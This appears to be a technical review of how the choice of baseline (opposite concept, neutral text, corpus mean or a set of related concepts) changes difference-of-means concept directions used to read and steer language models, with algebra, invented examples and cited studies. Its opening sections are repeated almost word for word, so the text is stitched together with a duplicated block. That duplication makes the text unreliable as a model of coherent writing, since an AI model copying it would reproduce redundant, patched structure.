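# Antonym, neutral and mean-centred baselines for concept directions in language models

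## What a concept direction is and why something has to be subtracted

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to represent a concept, such as love, honesty or formality. They use it to measure how strongly a text expresses the concept, or to push the model's writing towards it. They usually find one by running the model on texts that express the concept, averaging its internal activity, and subtracting a baseline, which is the average for other texts. Researchers have built baselines from texts about the opposite concept, neutral texts, a broad sample of all kinds of text, and texts about a list of comparable concepts.

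### Activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure then picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the result.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The mid-sized open models studied in *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) have 32 to 42 layers. Much later work relies on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back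 in. At any depth, then, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Some of what they add comes from other tokens in the text, so the vector at the last word of a film review can carry information about the whole review.

An activation is the value of this running vector for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one; the Llama model in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) has 4,096. Any single one of those numbers probably means nothing in particular. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept to sit on a single coordinate, so researchers look for directions that mix many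 coordinates. They can also intervene by adding a vector of their own, because the running vector is a sum, and what they add at layer 15 stays in it until a later layer removes it.

### A concept as a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. If it is right for sentiment, activations lie further along some direction in the residual stream the more positive the text is. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, trace the evidence back to the word vectors of 2013, which could be added and subtracted to capture relations of meaning.

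Researchers still disagree about what the hypothesis claims and how far it holds. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes it as surprisingly robust for many tasks, but cites growing evidence that some features lie along curved surfaces. One can compute a direction without settling these questions, because the standard method, an average and a subtraction, returns a vector whether or not the model represents the concept as a straight line.

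That recipe is the difference of means. Write $\mu_C$ for the average activation of the concept's examples at some layer and $\mu_B$ for the average activation of the baseline. Then

$$v = \mu_C - \mu_B .$$

Researchers need one vector from each example and get it in different ways. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, use pairs of short sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad" and take the activation at the last token, where the two sentences differ. Scherbakov and colleagues use a thousand whole stories for each pole (one of the two ends of a contrast) and average the activations over all tokens after the first fifty. When the examples come in matched pairs, subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then subtracting.

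Taking the difference of means is simpler than other ways of getting a vector from the same examples, and there is a good argument for it. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the difference of means is the best single vector to add to every baseline activation if the goal is to minimise the average squared distance to the matching concept activations. This is because the mean of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. They also compared it with three alternatives on Llama-7B-Chat, two of which use the axis of greatest variation and one of which uses a trained classifier. The difference of means gave the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours they tried. On corrigibility, roughly the willingness to accept correction, it reached 90%, and the next best method reached 82%.

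However, the theorem gives the best single step from a given set of baseline examples to the concept's examples, and doesn't determine which baseline examples to use.

### Reading and steering

Reading means scoring a text by the projection of its activation on the concept direction:

$$s(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$. The score is the distance that $h$ reaches along $v$. Some researchers also divide by the length of $h$, which turns the score into a cosine similarity, a number that is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Scherbakov and colleagues do this token by token, so that they can mark the words in a conversation where a concept shows up most strongly.

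Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to activations while the model generates text:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha v .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the direction. One of Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors contrasts intellectual honesty about limits with overclaiming. They gave Qwen3-8B a real user's request that the model argue for its superiority over similar systems. With the vector added at layer 25, at half the typical length of an activation there, the model began by asking which systems the user had in mind and offered to describe its capabilities and limitations. With the vector subtracted at the same strength, the model wrote, "I am the ultimate genius."

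### The offset

We have not yet explained why the formula needs $\mu_B$. If the concept's examples all express the concept, their average should contain it, and one could try steering with $\mu_C$ alone.

Nearly all activations at a layer share one large component, called the offset, whatever the text. As Jorgensen and colleagues put it, the whole cloud of activations lies away from zero in a consistent direction, and differences in meaning are variations within the cloud. Happy and sad texts therefore do not sit on opposite sides of zero, and the averages of even unrelated texts point in almost the same direction. This crowding of activations into a narrow range of directions is called anisotropy, and it means that even unrelated texts have activations with high cosine similarity.

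A made-up example with two coordinates shows why the offset has to be subtracted. The first coordinate holds the offset and the second holds the opinion of a film. Favourable reviews average (10, 2) and unfavourable ones average (10, −2). The two averages express opposite opinions, yet their cosine similarity is 0.92. Steering with (10, 2) pushes the model five times as far along the offset as along the opinion. When the same vector is used to read the opinion, a typical favourable review scores 10.2 and a typical unfavourable one scores 9.4, and nearly all of each score comes from the offset. Subtracting (10, 0) from both averages leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), which point in opposite directions.

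The strength of the effect depends on the model and the measure. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two measures. One is the average cosine similarity of randomly paired activations. The other is the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations, which is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they spread evenly in all directions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, reports a ratio of 0.95 over 169 vectors. That is very high, though I would expect vectors for demographic groups to have more in common than vectors for randomly chosen texts.

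## What a concept direction is and why something has to be subtracted

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as love, honesty or formality. They use it to measure how strongly a text expresses the concept, or to push the model's writing towards it. They usually find it by running the model on texts that express the concept, averaging the resulting activations, and subtracting a baseline, which is the average for other texts. Researchers have built baselines from texts about the opposite concept, neutral texts, a broad sample of all kinds of text, and texts about a list of comparable concepts.

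### Activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The mid-sized open models studied in *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) have 32 to 42 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely used description of this process, in which each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in.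 At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Some of what they add comes from earlier tokens in the text, so the vector at the last word of a film review can carry information about the whole review.

An activation is the value of this running vector for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one; the Llama model in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) has 4,096. Any one of those numbers probably means nothing in particular. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason for a concept to sit on a single coordinate, so researchers look for directions that mix many coordinates.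 The same additive structure also lets researchers intervene. If they add a vector at layer 15, it stays in the running vector until a later layer removes it.

### A concept as a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. If it is right for sentiment, then activations for more positive text lie further along some direction in the residual stream. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) trace the evidence back to 2013, when researchers found that simple arithmetic on word vectors captured meaning.

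Researchers still dispute how far the hypothesis holds and exactly what it claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes it as surprisingly robust for many tasks but cites mounting evidence of curved structure. One can compute a direction without settling these disputes, because the standard method, an average and a subtraction, returns a vector whether or not the model represents the concept as a straight line.

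That recipe is the difference of means. Write $\mu_C$ for the average activation of the concept's examples at some layer and $\mu_B$ for the average activation of the baseline. Then

$$v = \mu_C - \mu_B .$$

Each example has to supply one vector, and papers differ in how they obtain it. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of short sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad" and takes the activation at the last token, where the two sentences differ. Scherbakov and colleagues use a thousand whole stories for each pole (one end of a contrast) and average the activations over all tokens after the first fifty. When the examples come in matched pairs, subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same result as averaging each pole first and then subtracting.

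The difference of means is simpler than other ways of getting a vector from the same examples, and there is a good argument for it. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that, of all the fixed vectors one could add to every baseline activation, it gives the smallest average squared distance to the matching concept activations. This is because the mean of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. Im and Li also compared it with three alternatives on Llama-7B-Chat, two that use an axis of greatest variation and one that uses a trained classifier. The difference of means had the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours they tried. On corrigibility, roughly the willingness to accept correction, it reached 90%, and the next best method reached 82%.

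However, the theorem gives the best single step from a chosen set of baseline examples to the concept's examples, and doesn't determine which baseline examples to use.

### Reading and steering

Reading means scoring a text by the projection of its activation on the concept direction:

$$s(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$. The score is the distance that $h$ reaches along $v$. Some researchers also divide by the length of $h$, which turns the score into a cosine similarity, a number that is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Scherbakov and colleagues do this token by token, so that they can mark the words in a conversation where a concept shows up most strongly.

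Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to activations while the model generates text:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha v .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. One of the vectors in *From Stories to Features* contrasts intellectual honesty about limits with overclaiming. Scherbakov and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a real user's request to argue that it was superior to similar systems. When they added the vector at layer 25, scaled to half the typical length of an activation there, the answer opened with a question about which systems the user had in mind and an offer to describe the model's capabilities and limitations. When they subtracted the vector at the same strength, the output included the sentence "I am the ultimate genius."

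### The offset

If the concept's examples all express the concept, their average should contain it, so one could try steering with $\mu_C$ alone, without subtracting $\mu_B$.

Nearly all activations at a layer share one large component, called the offset, whatever the text. As Jorgensen and colleagues explain, the whole cloud of activations lies away from zero in a consistent direction. Differences in meaning, such as those between happy and sad texts, are variations within that cloud. As a result, the averages of unrelated texts point in almost the same direction. This crowding of activations into a narrow range of directions is called anisotropy, and it means that even unrelated texts can have activations with high cosine similarity.

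In a made-up example with two coordinates, the first holds the offset and the second holds the opinion of a film. Favourable reviews average (10, 2) and unfavourable ones average (10, −2), so the two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.92 despite expressing opposite opinions. Steering with (10, 2) pushes the model five times as far along the offset as along the opinion. The vector is also poor for reading opinions. A typical favourable review scores 10.2 on it and a typical unfavourable one scores 9.4, and nearly all of either score comes from the offset. Subtracting (10, 0) from both averages gives (0, 2) and (0, −2), which point in exactly opposite directions.

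The strength of the effect depends on the model and the measure. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two measures. One is the average cosine similarity of randomly paired activations. The other is the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations. This ratio is 1 if all activations point the same way and close to 0 if they spread evenly. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, reports a ratio of 0.95 over 169 vectors. That is very high, though vectors for demographic groups presumably have more in common than vectors for randomly chosen texts.

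Single activations can look much less alike. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the final activations of different prompts and finds an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 for a Pythia model, but only about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral models. The offset still matters in Llama because the difference of means uses averages. Averaging over many texts tends to cancel the parts of an activation that are peculiar to one text, but not the offset, which is common to all of them. If those peculiar parts are independent of each other, a cosine similarity of 0.2 between single activations becomes about 0.96 between two averages of a hundred unrelated texts each. The offset therefore makes up most of each average that the difference of means uses, even in models whose single activations are not very similar.

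### Four baselines

Anything that contains the offset could be subtracted, and there are several candidates. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares the sentence "This film is wonderful" with two others, which illustrate the two oldest choices.

The antonym baseline is the average activation on examples of the opposite concept, here sentences such as "This film is awful". One of the first steering vectors, from 2023, used an antonym baseline, subtracting the activation for the prompt "Hate" from the activation for the prompt "Love".

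The neutral baseline comes from text without the concept. For sentiment, this could be "This film lasts two hours", which offers no opinion of the film. An empty prompt or a plain instruction can also serve as the baseline. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note that the average vector for neutral sentences can be nonzero.

The corpus-mean baseline is the model's average activation over a broad sample of text, such as recipes, match reports, court rulings and film reviews. Subtracting this average is called mean-centring. Jorgensen and colleagues proposed it partly because many concepts have no obvious opposite. They wanted to steer stories towards genres such as fantasy, whose opposite is hard to name.

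The concept-set mean is narrower, averaging activations over a chosen list of comparable concepts. For example, it could be the average over reviews that call a film wonderful, awful, dull, frightening or moving. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's vector for "happy" starts as the average activation on stories about happy characters minus the average across all the emotions.

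### A choice that often passes for a detail

People often treat some of these baselines as interchangeable. EasySteer, a steering toolkit that appeared in September 2025, builds its vectors from positive examples that show the concept and negative examples that are either opposite to it (an antonym baseline) or independent of it (a neutral baseline). It uses the same formula for both baselines. Im and Li describe negative examples as ones that do not align with the target behaviour, but illustrate them with answers that show the contrary behaviour. *Selective Steering* (2026) uses the same difference of means with a negative set in which the feature is merely absent.

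This is reasonable if the offset is the main thing to remove, since every one of these baselines contains it. But a baseline contains other things too. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds vectors that shift a model from one word to another, notes that the difference isolates a concept only if the two sets of prompts differ in nothing else, and that in practice they often differ in length, syntax, answer format and task framing. Better matching would reduce these surface differences, but it would not settle which meanings to contrast. Courage minus cowardice and courage minus recklessness are different contrasts, however carefully one matches the sentences. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore hold that a concept's label does not specify a direction by itself, and they treat the concept and its opposite together as the unit.

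A line of algebra shows how much is at stake. Keep the concept's examples, replace baseline $B$ with baseline $B'$, and the direction changes by

$$(\mu_C - \mu_{B'}) - (\mu_C - \mu_B) = \mu_B - \mu_{B'} .$$

When the baseline for "wonderful" changes from sentences like "lasts two hours" to sentences like "awful", and the examples of "wonderful" stay the same, the direction for "wonderful" shifts by the full difference between the model's representations of the two baselines. The examples of "wonderful" cancel out when one direction is subtracted from the other.

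## What each subtraction keeps and what it cancels

Swapping one baseline for another changes a direction by whatever separates the two baselines. To work out what that is, one can split an average activation into parts and follow each part through the subtraction. Write the average for the concept's examples as

$$\mu_C = c + r_C + o ,$$

where $c$ is the contribution of the concept, $r_C$ is the contribution of everything else those examples tend to have in common, such as topic, genre or sentence length, and $o$ is the offset. The average for the baseline texts splits in the same way into $b + r_B + o$, where $b$ is the contribution of whatever those texts express in place of the concept. The direction is then

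$$v = \mu_C - \mu_B = (c - b) + (r_C - r_B) .$$

Subtracting any of the baselines removes the offset. It removes other content only to the extent that the two sets of texts share it, and any remainder stays in the direction and is labelled as part of the concept.

The four baselines differ mainly in $b$. Neutral text should make $b$ zero, which leaves all of $c$. With an antonym baseline, $b$ is the opposite concept, so the direction contains that concept with a minus sign. With a corpus mean, $b$ is the amount of the concept in average text, which is probably tiny for Elizabethan English but larger for politeness. With a concept-set mean, $b$ is the average over the listed concepts, so the direction loses whatever they all have in common. For example, a joy direction measured against a list of emotions loses much of what makes a text emotional.

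### Three jobs for one subtraction

Much of this algebra goes back to *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023), an August 2023 LessWrong post that preceded the mean-centring paper by Jorgensen and colleagues. The people who built the "Love" minus "Hate" vector had noticed that subtracting a paired prompt reduced the damage to a model's general abilities, but nobody had a principled explanation. The post suggests that the subtraction has several effects at once.

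Mean-centring removes the offset. In the post, the activation for "love" is modelled as love + centre, where centre is the mean activation over a sample of training text, so subtracting centre leaves love.

A subtraction can also isolate one feature among several. Stories about sports have an average of sports + stories + centre, and stories on many themes have an average of stories + centre. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves only sports.

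Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" brings in a second feature, unless love and hate are opposite ends of a single direction. The result is love − hate, which pushes a model towards love and away from hate. If hate were exactly −love, love − hate would equal 2 × love, and using the antonym would only double the length.

To test this on real averages, ojorgensen had ChatGPT write short stories in several genres (200 of them for fantasy) and averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, over each genre at layer 29. Multiplying an average by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into next-token scores gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens give some indication of what the average contains. The top eight tokens for fantasy, science fiction and sports all began with "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive" and "immense" and differed only in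 the eighth word, so the offset evidently outweighed the differences between genres.

Subtracting the corpus mean put "Elven", "enchantment" and "realms" in the fantasy list and "cosmic", "interstellar" and "asteroids" in the science fiction list. The sports list was worse, with "swirling", "clenched", "pounding", "longing" and "grit", words that would suit a tense story about almost anything. Subtracting the average over stories of many genres instead changed the sports list to "applause", "cheering", "spectators", "scoreboard", "Wembley" and "announcer", along with "clinch" and a fragment of that word. Both baselines contain the offset, but only the average over stories contains enough storytelling to cancel the storytelling in the sports examples.

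This evidence is weak, but it matches what the decomposition predicts. It consists of eight words per list from one layer of one old model, and ojorgensen calls it anecdotal and says they did not run a systematic experiment.

In another of the post's examples, the steering vector deliberately includes a second feature. GPT-2 Small was given an opening about a boy out kicking a football. Without steering, the boy went to the gym. With fantasy minus sports added, he went to a lake, where a strange creature woke him, and the story moved to an enchanted land. One completion is not enough to distinguish the effect of adding fantasy from the effect of subtracting sports, and fantasy minus the corpus mean might have worked just as well. The post's steering example for isolating a feature is even harder to interpret. The text describes the vector as science fiction minus all stories, but the settings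 below it are for science fiction minus sports, which is a different vector by the post's own algebra.

### Opposites measured from a common point

The antonym and neutral baselines have an exact relation to each other. Write $\mu_L$, $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ for the averages on love, hate and neutral text. Then

$$\mu_L - \mu_H = (\mu_L - \mu_N) - (\mu_H - \mu_N) ,$$

because the neutral average appears twice with opposite signs. This identity needs no assumption about how the model represents anything. An antonym direction is always the difference between two directions measured from neutral, and it doesn't matter which neutral text one picks, as long as it is the same for both poles.

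Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, use this identity and add a useful way of splitting the two neutral-baseline directions. Call half their sum $s$ and half their difference $d$:

$$s = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_L - \mu_N) + (\mu_H - \mu_N)\big], \qquad d = \tfrac12\,(\mu_L - \mu_H) .$$

Measured from neutral, the direction for love is $s + d$ and the direction for hate is $s - d$, where $s$ is the component they share and $d$ is the one that separates them. Subtracting hate from love gives the antonym direction, $2d$, which contains no $s$. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) computes the same shared component for sentiment, as the average of both poles minus neutral sentences. For film reviews, $s$ would mostly be the fact that the writer has an opinion, which the antonym subtraction cancels,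 and $d$ would be which opinion it is.

How much this matters depends on the angle between the two neutral-baseline directions. If they have equal length and a cosine similarity of $k$, then $s$ accounts for $(1+k)/2$ of each direction's squared length and $d$ for $(1-k)/2$. If they are exactly opposite, $k$ is −1 and $s$ is zero, so the antonym and neutral baselines give the same direction at different lengths.

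Real opposites can be far from that. Xu and Sun compared instructions to answer in an optimistic or pessimistic tone with a plain instruction, in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Measured from the plain instruction, the optimistic and pessimistic directions had cosine similarities of 0.2 to 0.5, so they point partly the same way. If their lengths are similar, they share a component that makes up between 60% and 75% of each one's squared length. Part of that component is presumably there because both instructions ask for a tone and the plain one doesn't.

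Features unrelated to the concept also cancel when both sets of texts share them. If love letters and hate mail both address the reader as "you", that feature cancels. The subtraction keeps differences between the sets even when they are unrelated to the concept. If the love letters are longer, length stays in the direction, and steering towards love may produce longer answers.

### An invented example

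As an example with invented numbers, suppose activations have four coordinates: warmth, intensity, talk about emotions, and the offset. Love and hate differ mostly in warmth, though hate is also slightly more intense. Both involve the same amount of talk about emotions. Average text contains a little intensity and a little talk about emotions.

| Texts | Warmth | Intensity | Emotional talk | Offset |
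|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 3 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Hate | −3 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Corpus mean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

An offset this large is plausible. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measured the common centre of activations at each layer. The centre's distance from zero grows from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 across those of Gemma-2. In most layers, the average activations of individual tokens are closer to the centre than the centre is to zero.

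Before any subtraction, love and hate have a cosine similarity of 0.96, nearly all of it due to the offset. Subtracting the neutral baseline leaves (3, 2, 2, 0) for love and (−3, 3, 2, 0) for hate, and their cosine similarity falls to 0.05. The two vectors are almost at right angles despite their opposite warmth values, because the warmth contributes −9 to their dot product while the shared intensity and emotional talk contribute +10.

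The same love and hate averages have a cosine similarity of −0.48 when measured from the corpus mean, because average text already contains some of the intensity and emotional talk that they share. The similarity is −1 when they are measured from their midpoint, as it would be for any two different averages. Whether a model represents love and hate as opposites therefore depends on the baseline. The corpus mean is no closer to a natural zero than the other baselines, since it consists of the offset plus whatever people happen to write about.

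The three baselines give these directions for love:

| Baseline | Direction for love | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | (6, −1, 0, 0) | 6.1 |
| Neutral | (3, 2, 2, 0) | 4.1 |
| Corpus mean | (3, 1, 1, 0) | 3.3 |

Subtracting hate from love doubles the warmth component, half of which comes from moving away from hate. The emotional-talk component cancels out. The intensity component becomes negative because hate is more intense than love. Steering with this direction should therefore make a text warmer and slightly calmer. Using the neutral baseline should also make a text warmer, but more intense and emotional. The corpus mean gives a milder version of the neutral baseline's effect.

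The neutral and corpus-mean directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so swapping them would probably make little noticeable difference. The hate and corpus-mean directions have a similarity of 0.84. The hate and neutral directions have a similarity of only 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees, although both come from the same examples of love and people would call either one the love vector. Neither is wrong, because someone who thinks of love as a passion would want the direction to include intensity, while someone who wants a chatbot to be kinder probably wouldn't.

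### One coefficient, three doses

The lengths in the table matter for steering because a longer $v$ moves the activation further for the same $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, the antonym, neutral and corpus-mean directions move it by 12.2, 8.2 and 6.6. A researcher who compared the baselines at that coefficient would move the activation nearly twice as far with the antonym direction as with the corpus-mean direction, and might mistake an effect of the larger shift for an effect of the antonym baseline.

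Experiments suggest that differences in length can distort comparisons between steering vectors. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes steering vectors that are each the average of 80 differences between activations for correct and wrong answers. Vectors from sources with a wider gap between the two kinds of answer had stronger effects, but giving all the vectors the same length removed much of that advantage.

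The vector's length also depends on how closely the differences for individual examples agree in direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points out that when they disagree, they partly cancel in the average, which makes the resulting vector much shorter. If many differences have the same length and an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.25, their mean has about half that length. Across 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun also found that steering was less reliable where the differences agreed less. A short vector therefore changes the model's activations less, and it may also be a sign that the data will produce unreliable steering.

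A baseline that includes the concept's own examples shortens the vector too. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut for cases without matched opposites, which is to subtract the mean of the full dataset. If a fraction $p$ of that dataset shows the behaviour, then

$$\mu_C - \mu_{\text{all}} = (1-p)\,(\mu_C - \mu_{\text{rest}}) .$$

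Including those examples shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction. The same is true for a concept-set mean. If the list contains only love and hate, subtracting its mean from love gives $(3, -0.5, 0, 0)$, which is the antonym direction at half its length.

The remedy is to compare baselines using vectors of equal length. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* rescales all its vectors to one common magnitude. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) divides each vector by its length, then sets the strength in proportion to the length of the activation being steered. Without such a step, published coefficients are hard to compare. In the forum post, ojorgensen steered GPT-2 Small at the same layer with the Shakespeare-minus-corpus-mean vector at a coefficient of 150 and the fantasy-minus-sports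 vector at 60, but the coefficients alone don't show which push was larger.

When the invented directions are all scaled to length 1, the antonym direction has a warmth component of 0.99, the corpus-mean direction 0.90 and the neutral direction 0.73. These differences come only from where the vectors point, which is what a comparison of baselines should measure. It is also sensible to test a range of lengths, since the direction that works best at a small length may not work best at a large one. Xenos and colleagues test every method over the same grid of strengths and take the best result for each. On emotions and personality traits, they count only strengths at which the text stays fluent and keeps to the prompt.

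Length makes no difference to reading, because the score divides by it.

### Where the algebra can fail

The identity for love and hate is exact, and so are the lengths and angles calculated from a given set of averages. The interpretation of the parts assumes that the contributions of concept and content add up, that the offset is the same in both sets of texts, and that any other difference between the two averages is independent noise.

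Additivity would mean that love contributes the same vector to a letter as to a conversation. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested an assumption of this kind on words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They split each word's average activation into an overall mean, a part for the word, a part for the grammatical class, and an interaction specific to that word in that class. If representations were additive, the interaction would be zero. In six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, it accounted for less than 1% of the variation across words and classes at the input. Its share grew with depth, to between 10% and 24% for nouns and verbs and between 5% and 9% for subjects and objects. After they removed the word's own part and the general noun–verb direction, a simple classifier could still use what remained to tell a word's noun uses from its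 verb uses, with at least 90% accuracy in the two largest models.

Subtracting hate letters from love letters leaves the general difference between love and hate, plus an interaction specific to letters. This interaction remains however many letters are used, so a direction built from letters alone may work less well on conversations. Using many kinds of text removes the interaction, provided both poles have the same mix, because interactions average to zero over the kinds of text that define them.

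In some tasks the model depends on the interaction. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the start and end months of one event and the start month of another event of the same duration. The second event's end month was among the model's three most probable next tokens 85% of the time. When they subtracted the interaction between the first two months from the activation at the last token, accuracy fell sharply around layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, keeping only the mean and the three-way interaction gave better accuracy than the unmodified model. This is an extreme case, since the answer depends on how the months relate and no sum of their separate contributions could supply it. Warmth or formality probably depends much less on such combinations, but a concept like sarcasm, where the words and the situation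 have to clash, might depend on them heavily.

Even when the vectors sum exactly, their effects on the model's writing may not. Xu and Sun steered with directions for Kantian and utilitarian ethics, each measured from a neutral instruction, and with the difference between the two. If effects were proportional to the vectors, the two separate effects, each counted towards its own framework, would sum to the effect of the difference. They did so within the margin of error in every comparison except one pair in the model OLMo, where the sum was about three times too large. The test used eight situations, so the margins of error were wide and it could have missed smaller failures.

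The offset is not quite constant either. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows that the length of an activation depends strongly on the token's position in the prompt, especially at the first token in Llama and Qwen models, and that lengths are much steadier across the tokens a model generates. The offsets may therefore not cancel if the concept's examples are averaged over whole stories but the baseline comes from a very short prompt. If the neutral average in the invented example had an offset of 25 instead of 20, love minus neutral would become (3, 2, 2, −5), and the offset would account for about 60% of its squared length. Taking activations from the same layer and from comparable positions avoids most of this mismatch.

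The assumption of independent noise fails in two quite different ways. If the noise really is independent, with variance $\sigma^2$ for a single text, then the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_C} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_B} ,$$

where $n_C$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of texts. A hundred examples of love set against a single neutral prompt give $1.01\,\sigma^2$, almost all of it from the baseline, and collecting more examples of love would hardly help. Matched pairs break the independence in a useful way. If "she loves her brother" and "she hates her brother" share most of their peculiarities, those peculiarities cancel within the pair, and fewer examples are enough.

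A systematic difference between the sets of texts is harmful because adding more texts doesn't shrink it. Xenos and colleagues introduced one on purpose. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted the instructions into five topics, and built two datasets of the same size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the examples from a single topic. Their baseline was the mean of the concepts' averages. With the skewed data, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and the steering score fell from 0.57 to 0.31 on a scale that runs to 2. When they removed the topic component from the vector, the score returned to 0.58, but this repair requires knowing which difference is unwanted. Their own method, which keeps only directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do, reached 0.54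 without topic labels.

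## Antonym baselines: subtracting the opposite concept

A single pair of opposite words is enough to compute an antonym direction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called activation addition, and its best-known example subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love".

### Love minus Hate

Turner and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on each of the two words and recorded the activations just before layer 6 of 48. They subtracted one set from the other, multiplied the difference by 5, and added it to the activations of a different prompt at the same layer. The remaining layers then ran as usual.

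The method pads the shorter prompt on the right until both prompts have the same number of tokens. It then subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at each position, without averaging, which gives a short sequence of vectors, one per token. It adds this sequence at a chosen place in the user's prompt and leaves the remaining tokens alone. Many later methods instead average over hundreds of examples and add the same vector at every token.

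Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult. With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." This opening favours the method, because Love minus Hate points from hate to love and the opening is already hateful.

In larger tests, Turner and colleagues scored continuations of 1,000 prompts for toxicity. Activation addition lowered the average score from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT 6.7B and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3 8B. OPT's text became less fluent, as its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Turner and colleagues also had models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Activation addition beat the competing methods at turning negative reviews positive. One method was better at turning positive reviews negative, but it reduced fluency far more.

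These experiments show that the vectors work, but they don't compare baselines. In the detailed tests on GPT-2 XL, Turner and colleagues subtracted a blank space from "weddings" rather than an opposite concept. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering.

### Whether the second prompt helps

In the forum post where they first described the method, Turner and colleagues wrote that adding "Love" alone works less well than adding a pair, and that subtracting even a blank space helps.

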